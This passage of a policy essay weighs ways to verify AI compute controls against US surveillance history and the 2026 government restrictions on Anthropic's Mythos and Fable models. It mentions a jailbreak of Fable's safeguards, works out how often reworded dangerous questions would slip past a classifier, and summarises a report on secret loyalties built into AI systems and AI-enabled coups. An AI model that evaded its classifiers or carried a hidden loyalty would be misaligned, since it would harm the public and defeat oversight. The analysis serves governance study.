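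None of this is ready. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with splitting the light signals and with manufacturing secure taps that can handle enough traffic, and calls for demonstrations and pilots. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the 1 December survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

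#### Secure chips and mathematical proofs

Some chips have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter the code being run. The chip signs a statement identifying the code it ran. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests forcing every request through access controls, safety filters and an audit log inside such an area, so that preventing misuse might not require anyone to monitor chats. The signed statement proves that the filter ran, and the information that gets out depends mostly on what is logged. Trusted execution environments are the most mature option, since manufacturers already sell the hardware, but attackers have repeatedly broken them. China might also suspect that Nvidia would help an American operator forge the signatures.

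Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust hardware, because an operator can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. They leak the least of any method that checks the computation itself, but MIRI notes that they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. In one small experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as producing the answer. At that rate, proving one token in a billion would take 0.1 per cent of a data centre's compute. But each proof may have to cover the whole conversation up to that token, which could take 10,000 times as much compute. To stay at 0.1 per cent, auditors would then have to check only one token in ten trillion, or wait for better mathematics.

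#### What spot checks can and cannot catch

These methods mostly rely on sampling, which intrudes little on privacy when the target is large. Suppose a billion people each have ten conversations a day, and a cheat disguises a trillion-token training run as a million long requests. Suppose also that checking any piece of the training run always identifies it as part of the run.

| Share of requests checked | Conversations checked per day | Chance of catching the training run | Chance of catching one dangerous question |
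|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | almost 100% | 0.1% |

An auditor who looked at one request in 100,000 would almost certainly discover the training run, and the sealed checker would examine one of the average person's conversations only about every 27 years. If the equipment worked, the two governments could probably enforce their deal with very little intrusion. To that extent, the critics are objecting to an early design.

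The same check would almost never detect the five people, because they need to ask about their virus only a few times. A classifier has to examine every conversation to catch a single question. It can do this inside a secure chip and refuse the request without storing it, so nobody learns who asked. But then the five people can reword the question and try again, with no record of their earlier attempts. If each new wording had a 1 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, 69 tries would give them an even chance of succeeding at least once.

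## What telephone and bank surveillance achieved

Spot checks would miss the five people, so a government would have to look at nearly everyone to find them. Governments have tried this before. For over a decade the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk to find terrorists, and banks in almost every country monitor customers' payments for criminal money. Both systems have long records of what they caught, who misused them and how hard they were to stop, though neither was built for anything like AI.

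### Phone records in bulk

A phone record shows the date, time and length of a call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The NSA began collecting these records in 2001 on the president's secret orders. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act and on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court renewed its order about every 90 days, according to the Board's summary, reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (barnoldlaw, 2014).

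An analyst who had reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism could look up every number it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third about 422,000. The NSA started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but it kept everybody's records for five years so it could follow any chain of contacts.

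Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Board reported the following January that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme came closest to success in the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

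Two of the five members dissented, as Free Government Information records. They argued that such a programme can be worth having before it has foiled an attack, and that it let the NSA quickly rule out accomplices inside the country. Supporters of denial could say much the same about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. But a separate presidential review group concluded that investigators could readily have obtained the useful records in time with ordinary court orders. If so, the programme is hard to justify as a precaution, because a much less intrusive method would have given the same protection.

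The Board also found that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 2015. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act a month later. By then, the Board notes, the details were public and members could debate them openly.

### The narrower successor

Under the new law the phone companies kept the records. The NSA needed a court order for a particular number and could follow its contacts for two steps instead of three. Even so, 40 targets produced more than 500 million records in 2017, counting duplicates. Some companies also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the programme, and by early 2019 it had stopped using the programme. Congress let the authority expire in 2020.

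The programme cost over $100 million in about three years, and PCLOB found that data errors kept recurring despite considerable effort to fix them. It gave the FBI new information only twice, and one of those cases led to a new investigation. A separate statement in the Board's report concluded that the programme was "not worth the candle", but added that a better-designed one, free of some of the new law's restrictions, might succeed.

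The narrower programme did not do noticeably better than the bulk one. The change protected privacy, since the government no longer held everyone's records, and it seems to have hardly reduced security, because the bulk programme had contributed so little to it. Many people had also moved from phone calls to messaging apps by then, so the phone records collected under both programmes mattered less every year.

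### Section 702

The Board thought much better of the programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA choose foreigners abroad and make American companies hand over those people's emails, messages and calls, including the content. The court approves the rules once a year but not the individual targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the government gets that message too.

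PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) credits the programme with helping to stop an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe and to bring several hostages home. The programme also helped the FBI warn an American transport hub that Chinese hackers were trying to break in. In that case, surveillance supported outmatching rather than denial. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information collected under Section 702.

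That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every article that used the information, whether or not the article would have been wrong or missing without it. Most of the examples come from the agencies that want to keep the programme, and the details remain classified. But the Board had access to classified material on both programmes and reached opposite conclusions about them, which is better evidence than the agencies' own claims.

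Targeting is only one possible reason that Section 702 worked better than the phone programmes. Section 702 also captures what people write, while the phone programmes captured only whom they called, and it is aimed at foreigners abroad, whom the NSA may target without showing probable cause. The failure of the narrower phone programme suggests that targeting alone was not enough.

### Searching for Americans

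The worst abuses of Section 702 came after collection, when the FBI searched the stored messages for information about Americans. The FBI could search without a warrant if it reasonably expected to find foreign intelligence or, in some cases, evidence of a crime.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | over 1.3 million |
| 2021 | nearly 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
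| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The first big drop is partly due to a change in how the FBI counted. CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023) gives the earliest figures and lists searches for journalists, a congressman, a local political party and more than 100 Black Lives Matter protesters. Common Dreams reported over 278,000 misuses in 2020 and early 2021. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the grounds that foreigners were trying to influence it. National Review reported that Justice Department lawyers found only eight of the search terms met the standard.

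In 2014 the Board had unanimously judged that Section 702 would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent". It was right in one sense, because the government can't use the programme to collect everything a protester writes, and many of these searches probably turned up nothing. But the data was easy to search, and some agents searched it for protesters. The same could happen to stored conversations with AI models, which would contain far more about most people than their emails to foreigners do.

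Most of the improper searches seem to have come from carelessness and misunderstanding of the rules, though the Board found several examples of "improper intent" in 2023, according to the Brennan Center. Congress responded in 2024 by requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search and the Justice Department to audit it. The department's inspector general found in 2025 that widespread improper searches appeared to have stopped, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). From April to November 2024, 98.5 per cent of searches followed the rules. At that rate, about 110 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would be improper.

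Klein (2026) told senators that this was good enough and that Congress should not require a court order, but there are reasons for doubt. According to a separate Brennan Center summary, the March 2025 court opinion revealed that the FBI had been using a filtering tool whose searches nobody counted or audited, though the Board's staff thought the harm to privacy was probably minimal because the results mostly overlapped with searches the FBI had already made. Searches on politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. In June 2026 Senator Ron Wyden told colleagues that a new court opinion, still secret, described "serious abuses", and he put the details in a classified letter (Wyden 2026).

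The Board's staff worry that the tighter rules now lead agents to skip useful searches because of the paperwork and the fear of punishment for a mistake. They cite a 2023 case in which the FBI disrupted a possibly imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying the suspect, partly thanks to such searches.

### New uses

The 2024 law also added international drug trafficking to Section 702's purposes and called for procedures that would let officials check every foreigner applying to travel to the United States against the data. It widened the set of businesses that can be made to help, which now covers what Goitein (2026) called "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The government told the Board that it has used this last power narrowly, as it promised Congress it would.

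Each extension had a sensible argument behind it, since drug overdoses kill far more Americans than terrorism does. A government that collected AI users' conversations to prevent pandemics would presumably hear equally good arguments for using them against drugs, fraud and child abuse. But surveillance has also been narrowed. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a target, even if the target neither sent nor received them. It stopped in 2017, and the 2024 law banned the practice.

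### What stopped the abuses

The secret court approved bulk phone collection for years, hearing mostly from the government. A leak changed that by letting people sue in open court and allowing the Board to discuss the programme in public. The law that ended bulk collection came two years after the leak, when the programme had been running for almost fourteen years. Leaks are an unreliable safeguard because they depend on somebody willing to break the law, and they can also expose secrets that deserved protection.

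The secret court was better at overseeing the FBI's searches, because Justice Department auditors reported violations to it and the department eventually published some of the court's opinions. Auditors with access to the logs and a court that could demand changes reduced misuse, but only after the FBI had made hundreds of thousands of improper searches.

The Board has since lost the quorum it needs to approve reports, because President Trump dismissed three of its members in January 2025. Its staff therefore produced the 2026 report, with one member remaining. An oversight body for AI could be weakened in the same way if the government it watched could remove its members.

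Expiry dates gave Congress a reason to keep revisiting the law, and the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that most changes to it have come with a renewal. Renewals can help both critics and supporters of surveillance, since the 2024 renewal restricted the FBI but also expanded the programme.

In June 2026, though, Congress could not agree on a renewal, and Section 702 expired on the 12th. Collection continued because the law lets existing court approvals run their course, and the court had approved another year in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over the data.

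If Congress does nothing by then, the government will need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court has been granting a few hundred such orders a year, far fewer than 350,000. Two Republican committee chairs have already asked the administration to prepare an executive order in case it is needed to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

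Supporters hope to revive the law through the annual defence bill, which might also carry the Chip Security Act. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Representative Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants this done before the new Congress arrives because he expects a later version to be very different. As of 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) had found no agreement on this plan or on whether the FBI should need a warrant.

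### How banks report their customers

Governments make private companies do most of the monitoring of payments. An American bank must establish who a new customer is, often find out who owns a corporate customer, and form some idea of how the customer will use the account. Software then raises an alert when payments look odd. An employee either closes the alert or sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. The law bars the bank from telling the customer about the report. The bank must also report all cash transactions above $10,000, and police can search both kinds of report without a warrant.

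FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and another 20.8 million reports about cash transactions. As far as banks can tell, law enforcement follows up on very few suspicious activity reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, 19 banks reviewed 16 million alerts in a year and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Typically about 4 per cent of the reports prompted a follow-up, or roughly one for every 625 alerts. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European investigators pursued about one report in ten.

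These figures partly reflect the difficulty of finding something rare among millions of innocent people, but they also reflect the penalties. Regulators fine banks for missing criminals and hardly ever for reporting honest customers, so banks report whenever they are in doubt. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after it left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, which gave compliance officers at other banks a strong reason to file more reports. AI companies that face lawsuits over users they failed to report have much the same incentive to report too many.

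The follow-up rate understates the value of the reports, because detectives search old ones when they already have a suspect. In a 2020 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, an estimated 72 per cent of staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in investigations. A report that looked useless when it arrived may help convict someone years later, which is also the argument for keeping everybody's records indefinitely.

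### How much criminal money gets stopped

In the best-known estimate, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime calculated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of it, probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol later estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. In a 2020 paper asking whether anti-money-laundering is the world's least effective policy experiment, Ronald Pol estimated that it has an effect of less than 0.1 per cent on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the money recovered.

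All of these numbers are uncertain. Criminals don't disclose their finances, so the total is extrapolated from scattered studies of drug markets, fraud and so on, and a different total would change every percentage. Some seizures come from ordinary police work and would have happened without any bank reports. But money seized is a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out payments that banks refused, taxes that governments recovered and people who went to prison.

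It also leaves out deterrence, which may be the largest benefit. Some people presumably never take up fraud because they couldn't spend the proceeds, but nobody can count them. Nearly every country has adopted similar rules, so there is no good comparison group. Higher fees from professional launderers would mean that the rules make crime less profitable, but reliable data on those fees is scarce. Pol's figures show that the system takes very little money from criminals, but not whether crime would be worse without it.

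A seizure rate of 1 per cent is far below the 99.99 per cent that might be needed to keep dangerous AI from small actors. The two figures measure different things, but a system that stopped most laundering would surely have found more of the money.

### What it costs, and who loses an account

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. That is about $25 per person, or nearly a fifth of what Bostrom allowed for the panopticon. The company stands to gain from a high estimate, and banks would do some of this checking anyway to prevent fraud. The Government Accountability Office examined 11 American banks and found much lower direct costs, at about 2 per cent of operating expenses for each of the three smallest and under 1 per cent for each of the three largest.

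Bank surveillance also leads some customers to lose their accounts, because banks often find it cheaper to drop a whole category of risky customer than to investigate each one. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk in the previous few years, often those of small businesses that handle a lot of cash. In 2015 a California bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the transfer companies' accounts. Many Somali families depended on that money for food. Charities that work in war zones have similar trouble.

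Nobody knows how many of these closures were mistakes. A bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them, and it rarely has to explain fully why it closed an account, so an innocent customer will find it hard to appeal. A scientist whom an AI company mistook for a bioterrorist would be in much the same position, although losing access to a chatbot is, for now, less serious than losing a bank account.

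Bank surveillance has expanded more steadily than Section 702. The United States began it in 1970 to combat tax evasion and organised crime, made money laundering a crime in 1986 during the war on drugs, and added terrorism as a target after 2001. International standards have also covered the financing of weapons programmes since 2012. The basic law has no expiry date, so Congress never has to decide whether to keep it.

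### Why chips are easier

Most of this history concerns calls and payments, which are far more numerous and easier to disguise than AI chips. People make billions of them a day, and a criminal's payment looks like anyone else's. But an inspector who finds 10,000 undeclared chips doesn't have to guess at anyone's intentions, so the poor record of bank reports is weak evidence about whether governments could find a large data centre.

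The record of telephone and bank surveillance is more relevant to watching the users of hosted models, where a company again has to pick out a few dangerous customers from their behaviour. Even there, an AI company can refuse a dangerous request. Banks can refuse payments too, but criminals can use cash instead, roughly as someone refused by a hosted model can turn to an open-weight one.

The bank rules' most useful warning for chip controls also comes from cash reporting. The $10,000 threshold dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth about $80,000 in today's money, and it stayed the same for over half a century. Inflation gradually extended the rules to people buying a used car, without a vote.

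Falling chip prices could likewise extend the reach of the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the price of computing power fell by 30 per cent a year, capacity that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $14,000 ten years later. A rule that affected almost no private individuals when governments signed it would then cover an enthusiast's home computer, even if the regulator never tightened it in response to better algorithms.

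## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Banks and chip owners can look up the threshold that applies to them. In 2026, Anthropic and then the US government cut people off from some of the world's strongest AI models without having published any such threshold. The restrictions required almost no monitoring, but they left a few executives and officials to decide who could use the models.

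### Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, would get access for defensive work, as would over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back or specified who should get access.

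This is close to the least intrusive way to deny access. Anthropic had to vet some 50 organisations and guard the weights, but it did not have to find the five people among a billion users, because only the vetted organisations had access.

The drawback was that one company now held a great deal of power. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, pointed out that a private company had "zero-day" exploits for almost every well-known software project. Such exploits use flaws that the software's developers don't know about. Anyone who stole the model's weights would have had the exploits too.

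At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials were worried at least partly about capacity rather than misuse, because they believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

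On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means 200,000, about one in 1,000 of them was included. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so limiting access was a way to give defenders time to prepare, much as Toner recommends.

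### Three days of Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, had much stronger safeguards. Its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many that were probably harmless.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying it would need a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to it cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).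 The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the restrictions as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

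The order affected more people because there was little surveillance. If Anthropic had held a passport number for every customer, it could have cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. A company that hosts a model can shut it off within hours, so the R Street Institute, a think tank, seems to go too far when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint to guard. But the company can't easily exclude one group of people unless it knows who its users are.

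### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. As Rozenshtein relates Sacks's account, the order was a reluctant last resort.

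Anthropic says the technique got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

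Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat. The government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders check its claims. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### How the models came back

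On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) describes the recipients as major US firms and government agencies. Fable remained unavailable. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a second letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models four days later.

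| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic, after talks with the government | Mythos Preview: about 150 more, once vetted |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Neither model: any customer |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | Mythos 5: an approved list. Fable 5: no customers |
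| 1 July | Anthropic, once Commerce had lifted the controls | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |

In return, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before, which inconveniences honest users doing ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and compute for joint research.

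Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is odd, because American law had no approval process for AI models. Anthropic also kept coordinating with the government on which other partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence. Access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

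### What the law allowed

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited two legal authorities. One is a regulation about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

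A harder problem for the government is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States legally counts as sending it to that person's country. Someone who downloads the weights has probably received the technology, but a Fable user receives only answers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on its answers. But giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export under the rules, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

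Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. He is less sure that this could justify a ban on all foreign access.

No judge ruled on the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff would mostly have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

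Members of Congress could ask questions about the order but could not lift it. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what would get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

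### The argument about capture

The episode makes it easier to see why some people worry that controls on AI could be worse than the dangers they are meant to prevent.Lacking access to a chatbot for eighteen days is still far less serious than living under a dictatorship.

One critic, who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, argues that whether slowing AI down is safe depends on how it is done. Anyone who controlled the world's compute would have enormous power, because compute matters so much and the controls would have to be severe. With democracies weakening, that person might use the controls to stay in office permanently. The critic thinks the result could be worse than extinction because it could include vast suffering.

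The same critic rejects the comparison between chips and uranium because a government can monitor uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity made from it. Chips are themselves a general-purpose tool, so controlling them strictly means intruding on all the people and businesses that use them. The critic spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Network taps and sealed environments may eventually provide a way, but nobody has yet built a working system. The critic accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules, and objects only to stricter controls.

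#### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan gave the classic account of lasting tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter. The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died because their successors did not share their convictions. Richer and freer countries abroad also made it hard for officials to keep believing in the system.

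Caplan thinks technology and politics could remove both weaknesses. Longer lives would put off the problem of succession, better surveillance would expose doubters, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one.

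These are guesses, but the 250-fold gap shows how much he values having many countries. This counts most heavily against Bostrom's global governance. MIRI's treaty would leave every country in place but give the United States and China a joint veto over the most important technology.

#### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. A person who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them might refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The report identifies three main risk factors:

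- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader rather than to the law.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that everyone else trusts, and it might spread if those systems helped to build their successors.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, designing weapons or planning a takeover.

Denying a capability to everyone else directly increases the third risk, because it gives the people who still have it an advantage. In April about 50 organisations, including the National Security Agency, had access to the most capable hacking model Anthropic had built.

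Davidson and his coauthors recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups so that they can check one another. Anthropic's list of partners seems to meet only part of this recommendation. It grew to about 200 organisations in many countries, but they used the model through Anthropic's service and did not hold the weights. Every partner lost Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June, which shows that they depended on both Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

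#### How long the controls last

The risk of capture also depends on how long the controls last. If there is the same small chance each year that somebody captures the system permanently, the total risk grows with every year the controls remain in place.

| Chance of capture per year | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
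| 2% | 4% | 18% | 55% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The chance may also rise as AI takes over more of the economy, or fall as courts and legislators gain experience. But a head start of a year or two is much less risky than a treaty that lasts for decades, which is a point in favour of Toner's limited version of denial.

If controls cut the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by one point, they would be worth having unless the dictatorship was more than five times as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is far worse than extinction could accept both estimates and still reject the controls.

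### The nearby plan

The events of June come fairly close to confirming the warning, made in the debate over Plan A, that any plan to spread power has a similar version in which the people running it gain more by keeping the power themselves.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order specified that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorised compulsory licences for AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies that did not follow the voluntary route now knew his bureau had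 "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

So within ten days a voluntary scheme had a compulsory power behind it, without any change to the scheme's text. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and the government lifted the restrictions. The argument depends only on officials being able to switch to the harsher version whenever they found it useful.

The argument goes too far if it means that power-sharing never works. Presidents would also gain personally from ignoring elections, yet many leave office on time, largely because soldiers, judges and civil servants would not go along with them. Davidson and his coauthors worry that AI could make those people unnecessary. If they are right, old constitutions are weaker evidence that power-sharing can last than they seem, and it matters a good deal whether an order still needs humans to carry it out. The order on 12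 June did need them, but only to switch off a service.

### Whether a race would be worse

Supporters of controls, including Kokotajlo and Scher et al., reply that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. What happened with Mythos in April supports their argument. No regulator was involved, and the managers of one company decided which banks and software firms could defend themselves with the best tool available. Abolishing every government control would have left that decision with those managers.

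On the other hand, Anthropic expected many rivals to catch up within a year. A gap that short spreads capability quickly, which makes it harder to keep dangerous AI from small actors but helps the balance of power. If AI starts to do most AI research, though, a company that is six months ahead might pull away from the rest. People have good reason to fear the race more than the regulator if they expect that to happen soon, and the regulator more if they expect the leaders to stay close together.

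The June order also supports the AI Futures Project's point that the government can already block a model, here under a 2018 law that Congress did not write with AI models in mind. A new statute might make blocking easier or limit it to fewer cases. Séb Krier's objection to building machinery for repression applies more strongly to network taps than to a statute that limits blocking.

### Can a company check a government?

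Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a partial test of whether a company can stop a government from misusing AI. Anthropic refused to supply a version of its model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military and its contractors from using its products.

The refusal held, at least for a while, and the government found it needed Anthropic. By mid-April, officials were negotiating for access to Mythos while still trying to blacklist the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's label.

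But a company can withhold only its own model, and the Pentagon was free to ask a competitor. Anthropic had bargaining power because no one else had a comparable model, and it estimated that this lead would last a year at most. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, got Mythos anyway, on terms that are not publicly known.

The June order showed how much pressure the government could apply in return. The Pentagon's label was still in force, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) described "bad blood" between the two sides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order in public. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and OpenAI also complained about government reviews of its model. But a company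 that expects such treatment may be less willing to refuse future government requests.

This check is uncomfortable even when it works. Many people will be glad that a company refused to help with mass surveillance, but the same freedom would let another company refuse something voters had every right to ask for.

### Safeguards against the record of 2026

Critics and supporters of denial propose many of the same safeguards. The 2026 events give some idea of which would have made a difference.

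#### Expiry dates

A 14-day limit would have ended the June order on June 26, unless Lutnick renewed it. He partly relaxed the order that day anyway, so the public would have got Fable back only a few days sooner. An expiry date would have mattered more for the Pentagon's label, which lasted for months. Expiry dates help most if renewal requires new evidence and a decision by a different official, because an official who can renew an order alone will probably do so.

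#### Several controllers

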